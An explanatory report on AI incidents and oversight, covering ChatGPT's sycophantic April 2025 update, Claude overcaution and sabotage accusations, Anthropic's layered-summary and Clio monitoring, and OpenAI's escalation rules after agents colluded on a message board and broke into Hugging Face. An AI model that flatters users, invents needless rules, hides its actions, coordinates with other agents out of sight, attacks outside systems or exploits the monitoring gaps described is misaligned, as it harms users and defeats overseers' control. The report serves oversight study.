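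One customer avoided the privacy problem by studying her own team's records, which she could read without anyone's permission. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions and published her findings on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She also knew what her team was trying to do. But she dated the decline to February, before any change that Anthropic named. Anthropic may have missed an earlier cause, or something about her team's work may have changed. Other customers' records could help show which, because those customers are unlikely to have changed their work at the same time.

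Fortune (2026) reported that in the meantime some users had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. The company repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately traded some reasoning for speed in March and told users so in the product. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links the problems to an industry-wide shortage of computing power.

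In June 2026, Anthropic did weaken some answers on purpose without telling users. Its new model, Fable 5, had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing other AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would tell users when a safeguard took effect, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. Hidden limits make diagnosis harder because users, and engineers who don't know about the policy, can't tell whether it or a fault caused a worse answer.

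In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained it to do so. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that he attributed some of the trouble to overcaution, in which Claude invents extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. As evidence of sabotage, one developer said that a model he had trained with Claude performed worse than one a rival system had trained in a sixth as many steps, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026). Sabotage, overcaution or an ordinary programming mistake could have produced that result.

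## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: testers' doubts against favourable numbers

Anthropic's engineers lacked the information to explain the complaints about Claude. OpenAI had made a different mistake four months earlier, when it released an update to ChatGPT because test scores and trial users' reactions were good. The people who approved the update knew that some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about how it behaved. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it.

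The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from 29 April 2025, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account from 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, adds that the model fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

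| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Sam Altman announces that it improved "both intelligence and personality" |
| 26 and 27 April | Complaints spread; by Sunday OpenAI agrees that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
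| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | All users have the previous version again |

### What the people deciding knew

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. A version called HH did best. The company's experts also talked to the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check".

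| Check | What it covered | Result | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on set questions before release | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good | Flattery, which no test measured |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | Most of the harm that flattery does to ordinary users |
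| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return daily | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off | How common or serious the fault was |

It is less certain how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and that it opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

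Both accounts could be true if the team wrote about sycophancy in its channel but told the decision-makers only that the model felt "off". The employees gave their account months later, when everybody knew what had gone wrong, so they may have remembered their warning as clearer than it was.

### Collecting a report and giving it weight

OpenAI says it had to choose between releasing the update and holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the trial users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

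A company can fail to collect a report, or collect it and give it no weight. The leaders of OpenAI's response in July 2026 had never received the earlier reports about the agents' message board. In April 2025, the testers' doubts had reached the people deciding, so a shared incident log would only have stored them a second time. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the decision would have been different without the report. OpenAI would have released the update either way. The doubts prompted a discussion, but under the review process they had little chance of changing the outcome. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress.

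The estimated probability of a problem depends heavily on how much weight the A/B test gets. Suppose 1 update in 10 makes a model too flattering, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 15% of the others. Their unease, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 31%. If a manager believes that good A/B results are four times as likely for a sound update as for a flattering one, such results bring the estimate back to 10%.

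But people tend to like flattery. If 90% of flattering updates do well in A/B tests and only 60% of sound ones do, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the update is flattering to 40%. A good result can therefore reassure or worry a manager, depending on what makes users click thumbs up. The good offline scores should have had a ratio of about 1, because none of those tests measured flattery.

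The A/B test also shared a bias with the training. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the finished model partly by the same kind of clicks, which were poorly suited to detecting any flattery that the training clicks had taught.

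### The case for the numbers

There are good reasons to trust measured results over impressions. An A/B test covers far more people than a team of specialists can. Specialists also know the old version well and may dislike any change to it, which could easily have been the only reason they complained about tone and style. Engineers can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix or when they have fixed it, and if one such comment could stop a release, the company would release very few updates.

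Usage measurements also limit how much decisions depend on employees' personal taste. When Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, introduced them in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. Until then, they had mainly cared whether a demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a few employees could hardly know what suited all of them.

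The weight of the testers' doubts also depends on their record. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five, their unease about this one would have meant very little. The company's accounts don't include that history, so outsiders can't estimate the true likelihood ratio. OpenAI could estimate it by recording every doubt raised before a launch and what happened afterwards.

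### Why the numbers were a poor guide here

These arguments apply only to what the numbers measure. The testers doubted that HH behaved well, not that users liked it. A popular model can behave badly, so the A/B results did not contradict them. OpenAI used expert testers to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so overruling them because those tests looked good defeated the purpose of asking them. Willison (2025) likewise considers this the biggest mistake in the episode.

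The objection should also have carried weight because it came from Model Behavior, which had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and was unlikely to object to warmth as such. A complaint that something has gone too far is stronger evidence from people who generally favour it than from a habitual critic.

The A/B test was also a poor measure of lasting effects. OpenAI admits that it focused on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Counting return visits covers a longer period, but a user's growing dependence would look like success. In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since troubled people may use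 ChatGPT more, but the finding was a reason not to treat more frequent use as proof of a better product.

Before deciding, OpenAI could also have checked the testers' impression by measuring it. Testers could have written 100 messages describing bad ideas and counted how many each version praised. If the old model had praised 20 and the new one 50, OpenAI would not have had to rely on an impression. The test would have taken days at most. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own behaviour guidelines discouraged sycophancy.

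### What users added within days

Users supplied the examples that the testers' warning lacked. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a more serious case, in which someone wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking medication. Such posts showed that the flattery extended to decisions that could hurt people.

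The complaints about the update were also much easier to interpret than the complaints about Claude. Many people described the same behaviour, and it began when everyone received the same update, so OpenAI needed only a weekend to accept that the update was at fault. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, and the average user may still have liked HH, so they didn't prove that the A/B test had measured users' preferences wrongly. OpenAI had to decide that some kinds of popularity were bad for its users, and it could have decided this before the release.

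Users noticed the change from the previous version more readily than the faults both versions shared. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. One of these was GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG rather than going back further because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

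Altman had already received signs of a slower problem in March, when people emailed him about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody else had. He asked several senior colleagues to investigate. But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. OpenAI therefore failed to collect evidence about the slower problem, and it also gave too little weight to the evidence it had about HH. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a pattern that continued through the spring and summer.

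### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. "Proxy measurements or qualitative signals" of these problems could block a launch even if A/B results looked good. This gives testers' judgements more weight without giving any tester a veto. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, publish the known limitations of smaller updates and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release in an "alpha" phase.

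OpenAI has expanded its testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced published measures of mental health responses and emotional reliance, which the April launch process had not covered. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a further test, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Some outside evidence suggests that the models improved too. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI itself reports that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, a figure that Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* repeats.

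Popularity continued to influence OpenAI's decisions. The company replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored GPT-4o for paying customers after they protested. In October, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It cited falling use, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had also said internally that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain.

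The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on the 2025 list, so OpenAI acted as it had promised. But a company can count lies and unauthorised actions, so the cancellation doesn't show what would happen if a model scored well and only the testers distrusted it.

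A decision the month before was more like the one in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. The company released it anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Favourable results from users again outweighed a warning from another source. This time the experiments measured the behaviour itself instead of whether users were pleased, and OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two sets of results differed. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

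Even so, a trial with real users can easily miss a rare harm. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is about self-harm and a model handles 1% of those badly, a million conversations will contain about 10 failures. A new model that fails 50% more often would produce about 15, and chance could explain the difference. Whether the August experiments were reassuring depends on how many conversations about self-harm they included.

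On 29 October 2026, OpenAI did the opposite and accepted worse scores for a better tone. It gave users of the free and cheapest plans a less flattering, more concise version of GPT-6 Luna. Infobae reports that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on MentalHealthBench also fell, from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI published these drawbacks, in line with its promise about known limitations, but gave the factual error rates only in a chart. Its release note had no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders could not tell how much the update had reduced it.

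The evidence on the opt-in phase is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI tested a merged version of ChatGPT's chat and work modes on a small group of Pro subscribers and invited their feedback. Some complained that it had lost its personality. This test resembles the promised phase, but it was of a product redesign, and the subscribers do not appear to have volunteered. Volunteers might not have stopped HH, since people who sign up to try a chatbot early may enjoy flattery as much as the A/B testers did. But they can explain in writing what they like or dislike, which gives OpenAI more information than a thumbs-up.

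## Anthropic's layered summaries: finding patterns that no single session shows

Anyone who read one of the bad conversations could see that ChatGPT's April 2025 update flattered people. Some misuse, however, consists of sessions that are harmless individually but harmful together. Suppose an AI agent posts a five-star review of the same kettle in each of 200 sessions. Posting a review is an ordinary task, so nothing in a single session would lead a monitor to flag it. But if the 200 reviews appear under 200 invented names, they deceive the shop's customers.

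To solve this, a monitor has to compare the contents of the sessions, because adding up their suspicion scores isn't enough. If a session that posts a fake review looks just like one that posts an honest review, its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying 200 such ratios still gives 1. The evidence is in what the sessions have in common, such as the product and the phrasing, and in what differs, such as the names.

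### From session to summary to reviewer

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method. A model summarises each interaction (a prompt and Claude's output), then summarises the summaries, and people read the result. Each session in the kettle example counts as one interaction.

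| Step | What goes in | What comes out in the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction summary | One session, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images | A few hundred tokens: "User supplied a five-star kettle review under the name Dana P. Claude posted it. English." |
| Usage summary | Up to hundreds of interaction summaries, usually from one user | "All 200 sessions posted five-star reviews of one kettle under different names. Possible review fraud. See sessions 12, 87 and 141." |
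| Human review | The usage summary, the cited sessions and a random sample | A verdict, and perhaps a warning or a ban |

Summarising each session first makes it possible to compare them. If each session in a batch of 200 contains 100,000 tokens, the batch contains 20 million, far too many for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each total only 60,000. For an account with many thousands of sessions, the model could summarise batches of summaries and then combine the results.

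Anthropic's instructions to the model define several levels of harm, with examples, and the model assigns one level to each usage summary. Staff use this label to decide which summaries to read. Anthropic also instructs the model to flag obviously harmful use that the definitions don't cover. The model did so when users tried to buy components and chemical precursors for explosives.

A reviewer who agrees that a usage summary looks suspicious opens the sessions it cites, along with some random ones. The random ones matter because the model chose the citations and may have chosen the three worst of 200. The kettle batch could have an innocent explanation, since a shop moving its customers' reviews to a new website would produce much the same pattern. The original sessions would probably show which explanation is right, since they might contain a file of dated reviews with order numbers, or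 an instruction to make up 200 customers.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original sessions, some from real users and some from the company's own testers. The team rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge whether the session was harmful, and 98% complete enough to do so. If errors occurred at random, the kettle batch would contain about eight inaccurate summaries and four incomplete ones. The pattern would still be easy to see in the remaining 188 or so.

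But the raters judged each summary only against its own session. They could rate a summary complete even if it left out the name on a review, because that name is a trivial detail in a single session. The changing names across sessions reveal the fraud, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the summaries preserve such patterns.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that usage summaries are harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences, but reviewers found them highly reliable in practice. The team also measured precision (the share of flagged accounts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking accounts that the system flagged), but the post gives neither figure. In the workflow it describes, reviewers opened the original sessions only if the usage summary looked suspicious. Nobody would have checked an account whose summary wrongly looked innocent, so the true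 recall could be lower than the measured one.

Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic concludes that its existing protections mostly worked, and Claude did regularly refuse forbidden tasks. But the result could also mean that the summaries missed something worse.

### Clio: patterns across accounts

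Grouping sessions by user fails if the 200 reviews come from 200 accounts, since each account's summary would contain only one review. Anthropic already had a system that could search across accounts, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and summary, and arranges the clusters from broad to narrow. An analyst could go from "writing" to "writing kettle reviews" without opening a conversation.

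In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The result shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than recognising misuse.

Clio has two versions with different privacy rules. The research version leaves out private details, discards small clusters and has a model check the cluster summaries for anything identifying. The *Clio* paper does not give the minimum size, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a cluster. The safety version has neither the minimum size nor the model's check, because Anthropic wants to find the accounts responsible. A few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

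The safety version exposed three kinds of coordinated abuse:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the accounts belonged to a spam network, which Anthropic identified in late September 2024.
- Many accounts used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one such violation, and it removed these because they were coordinated.
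- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

In Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, Clio co-author Miles McCain said of the spam case that generating keywords for one's own blog is fine, but doing it abusively across many free accounts is not. Several abusers used formats that a search for identical text would not have caught, but Clio grouped them because their meaning was similar. In each case, staff investigated before removing anyone. These are Anthropic's own successes, and they don't show how many networks Clio missed.

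Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions that Claude answered about roughly 250,000 conversations. The outside groups received only grouped results. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. When the results revealed violations of its rules, the company passed the grouped data to its Safeguards team.

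The pilot also tested the privacy protections. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which will improve privacy but hide more small groups from outside researchers.

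### Details, blind spots and false patterns

A detail that the first summary omits is missing from every summary above it. Suppose all 200 kettle reviews praise the "whisper-quiet lid", but the interaction summaries record only "positive review". The repeated phrase then can't appear in the usage summary, and the batch may look like the work of an agency with 200 satisfied customers. A similar loss occurs when a monitor sends an alarm instead of its full reading.

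Anthropic's citations let a reviewer recover such details, but only after something in the summary makes the reviewer suspicious. Random checks of accounts that look innocent would help find details that reviewers would otherwise miss. If the company still has the original sessions, it can also summarise them again with a better question, such as whether any distinctive phrase appears in more than one session.

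A mistake repeated across summaries does more damage than random errors. If the model classifies posting reviews as routine marketing and leaves out the names, it will probably do so in all 200 summaries, and the 96% and 98% ratings do not protect against this. Someone might also write text meant to mislead the summariser, which is why Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret. The company also uses ordinary classifiers, which may flag what the summariser leaves out.

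The model can also make the opposite mistake. In its guidance to the outside researchers, Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, and the model tends to find a problem when asked for one. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to give the model a "nothing notable" option and not to treat cluster sizes as measurements of how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and in the original tests about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description.

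Even an accurate summary may describe a harmless pattern. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) points out that ordinary users also coordinate, as when hundreds of students have the same homework deadline or a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for unusually coordinated groups will always find some. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's policy of not punishing accounts based on Clio's clusters alone.

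Layered summaries, like other offline monitoring, are written after the agent has acted, and a pattern also takes time to form. Summarising an account after every 20 sessions instead of every night would shorten the delay but cost more. When Anthropic launched computer use, it relied on live classifiers and standing instructions to Claude to prevent the harms it expected, and used summaries to find harms it had not expected.

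The cost is modest for short conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 of them for $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, 50 million transcripts a week, the lower estimate for Anthropic's internal agents, would cost about $24,000 a week. The true figure would probably be much higher, since agents' transcripts can be very long and a model has to read all of them at the first level. The second level costs much less because it handles far less text, only 60,000 of the 20 million tokens in the kettle example.

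### Compared with a fixed threshold

The simplest alternative is to score every session and send those that reach a fixed threshold to a reviewer. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and each kettle session scores 15, the reviewer receives none of them. If the company lowers the threshold to 15, and 1 in 100 sessions involves an honest review, the reviewer receives 10,000 honest sessions from every million. Adding up scores by account doesn't help much. The kettle account reaches 3,000, but so does a shop that uses the agent for 200 chores scoring 15 each.

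| | Fixed threshold | Summaries by account | Clio's safety version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reviews from one account | Misses them | Should find them | May find them |
| 200 reviews from 200 accounts | Misses them | Misses them | Should find them |
| One extremely harmful session | Can find it, perhaps in time to stop it | Can find it later | Will probably miss it |

A company therefore needs the threshold as well. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. But it can help the company correct its classifiers. Anthropic learned from Clio's clusters that its classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with job applications and often missing translations of explicit text.

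Some experimental evidence supports looking across sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, report that a detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6% of misuse cases, one that read a compressed history caught 72.0%, and one that kept a running list of evidence caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement came from combining sessions, and the choice of method made much less difference.

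### Who keeps the sessions

Many business customers use AI models under "zero data retention", where the provider deletes their prompts and answers after processing them and so can't compare sessions later. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic argues that its classifiers can detect some misuse, such as state espionage and data extortion, only by examining many requests together.

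The argument justifies keeping data for some time, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic gives no reason for choosing 30 days. Someone who posted one kettle review a day would never have more than about 30 reviews in the stored data. Keeping data longer would reveal more slow campaigns, but a leak would then expose more of what customers typed.

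In August, OpenAI announced a different arrangement, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions, including coordination between accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. Under the new system, the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. According to its documentation for developers, OpenAI may still withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

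Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies, but the difference is smaller than "zero retention" suggests. OpenAI's system also needs stored conversations to compare, even if the customer stores them.

Anthropic soon moved closer to the same design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, announces a system that lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic planned to release an early version in late November. Software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it detects a possible problem, the customer and Anthropic both receive alerts. The customer's alert includes details of the transcripts, which Anthropic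 can't read.

This protects privacy well, but it leaves the customer to trace a pattern back to the original sessions. A bank whose access keys were stolen has good reason to do that carefully, while a firm that is itself posting fake kettle reviews does not. The design also doesn't close the population-scale monitoring gap, because the provider can't tell from an alert with only a category and a severity that several firms are praising the same kettle.

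## OpenAI's revised rules for escalating warnings

Anthropic's layered summaries help its staff notice a pattern, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, people had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the tests continued. On 26 August 2026, the company announced new rules on who must be told of a warning and when a run must stop. Most of these rules speed up the decision on each report, and only a few bring separate reports together.

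### The rules and their status

OpenAI's technical report lists the rules under the heading "Changes made", although several were still plans. The table gives the latest status OpenAI has announced for each.

| Rule | Status | Failure it addresses | Pooling or speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common monitoring baseline | Under construction in August | Some environments keep too few records | Makes pooling easier |
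| Chain-of-thought monitoring of research | In force for frontier training runs and evaluations | No suitable monitor is running | Adds reports, and pools evidence within a case |
| Severity levels | In development in August | Staff see a serious sign and don't escalate it | Speed |
| Named teams | Planned in August | Each team assumes the problem is another's job | Pools expertise |
| Decision rights | Planned in August | Nobody knows who may stop or restart a run | Speed |
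| 30-minute rule | In force, as an expectation of staff | Staff let a doubtful alarm pass | Speed |
| Automatic shutdown | Monitors could order a stop by November; shutdown when staff don't respond was planned in August | The response is slow or absent | Speed |

The common baseline would give every research environment the same records of access rights, network traffic and changes to the systems that control the infrastructure. An analyst could then compare two environments without first working out which records each one lacked. OpenAI was also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that check whether existing alarms work and could reveal, for example, a disconnected monitor.

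Chain-of-thought monitoring was further along. It covers all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and every use of the stronger Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI gave three examples of behaviour for the severity levels: trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents or runs without permission, and getting round another company's security controls. The people who saw the message board in May and June had each seen at least one of these. With such a list, they would have had to escalate what they saw without first judging whether the agents were dangerous. But a list includes only what somebody has thought of, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour can take new forms. The list would therefore need a category for strange behaviour that fits no other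 entry.

The rule on named teams comes closest to pooling observations. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join a response, and mentions specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). A security engineer and an alignment researcher who examine the same alert can combine what they know. But they would contribute only what they remembered or thought to look up, so they could easily miss what another team saw six weeks earlier.

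OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. The authority to approve restarts may matter most, because whoever holds it has a good reason to ask every team what it has seen. The August plan assigns that authority but doesn't require the approver to ask.

### Half an hour to rule out a problem

The most specific rule covers the most serious alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't prove within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, but under the new rule they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong.

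The rule makes sense only if missing a real problem is much worse than pausing needlessly. If responders think an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, pausing is worthwhile when a miss would be at least 19 times as bad as a needless pause. That is easier to accept when an agent may be attacking another company than when it may have looked up an answer on a public website, so limiting the rule to severe alerts is sensible.

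CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that unresolved issues "will automatically pause the work". OpenAI's own wording is weaker and leaves it to people to pause the work. In August, the company was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule only for chain-of-thought monitors, which produced none of the warnings from May to July. OpenAI intends its wider protocol to cover employees' reports and other automated monitors, but that protocol was still a plan in August. Until it takes effect, the 30-minute rule may not apply to a port-scanning alert like the one in June.

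### One alert, minute by minute

Suppose OpenAI is training a model to do bookkeeping. One agent can't find a ledger it needs, so it leaves a note in a shared folder of templates asking other agents for a copy. The times are invented, and the example assumes the alert counts as severe.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent leaves the note and continues working |
| 14:12 | The agent's turn ends, and a reviewer model reads the recent transcript and flags the note |
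| 14:16 | An investigative agent reads further back and finds that an agent in another run has replied |
| 14:18 | The system pages the security team and the researchers responsible for the run |
| 14:21 | A responder opens the alert |
| 14:35 | A researcher points out that some runs allow agents to exchange messages |
| 14:44 | The team checks the run's description, which doesn't mention messages |
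| 14:48 | Nobody has shown that the alarm is false, so the responder orders a stop |
| 14:48:35 | By now, the model can produce no more output for that job |

Without a deadline, the responder might have waited until the next morning for someone who knew the settings, while the agents kept exchanging notes. The deadline makes missing information a reason to pause. Calling in a second team also helped, because the security responder hadn't known that some runs permit messages.

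But if another team had found a similar note in a different folder three weeks earlier, none of these steps would alert the responders to that report. They might stop one job, correct one setting and restart the training that evening without realising that the habit had spread.

The stop at 14:48 depends on Control Room, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as a central way to track and stop models' research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job receives a unique ID. Before a model produces more output, the software that runs it checks whether that job still has permission. A monitor can withdraw permission without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. However, in November this safeguard still covered only frontier research, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая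 за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The job ID could also serve as a shared identifier. If a transcript flag and a network alarm both include it, responders can tell immediately that both concern the same job. The job ID would not connect the two bookkeeping runs, which might have different IDs, or the note from three weeks earlier.

### How long a stop can take

The 35-second limit applies only after a person or monitor orders a stop. Detecting the problem and deciding to stop come first and can take much longer. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If an agent misbehaves just after a check, and the notification and the decision each take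 the full half hour, about 90 minutes could pass before the stop.

Agents can do a lot of damage in that time. On 11 July, they posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers. But OpenAI can respond faster than its targets require. In the September breach, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes.

OpenAI also reacted more strongly in September than in June. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for its frontier models, Diario TI reports. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This suggests that the company had begun to treat a failure of isolation as a reason to stop training. But the breach came only two months after the Hugging Face attack, when people were alert to the danger, and caution may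 be harder to maintain after a year without incidents.

### What old transcripts revealed

While investigating the July attack, OpenAI searched millions of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs for signs of misbehaviour. Pooling them revealed trends that no single transcript could show. In one training run behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Counting the flags without grading their severity would have missed this increase.

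OpenAI also compared the message board with its test results. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. A company that knows which tasks its models never solve could monitor attempts at them more closely.

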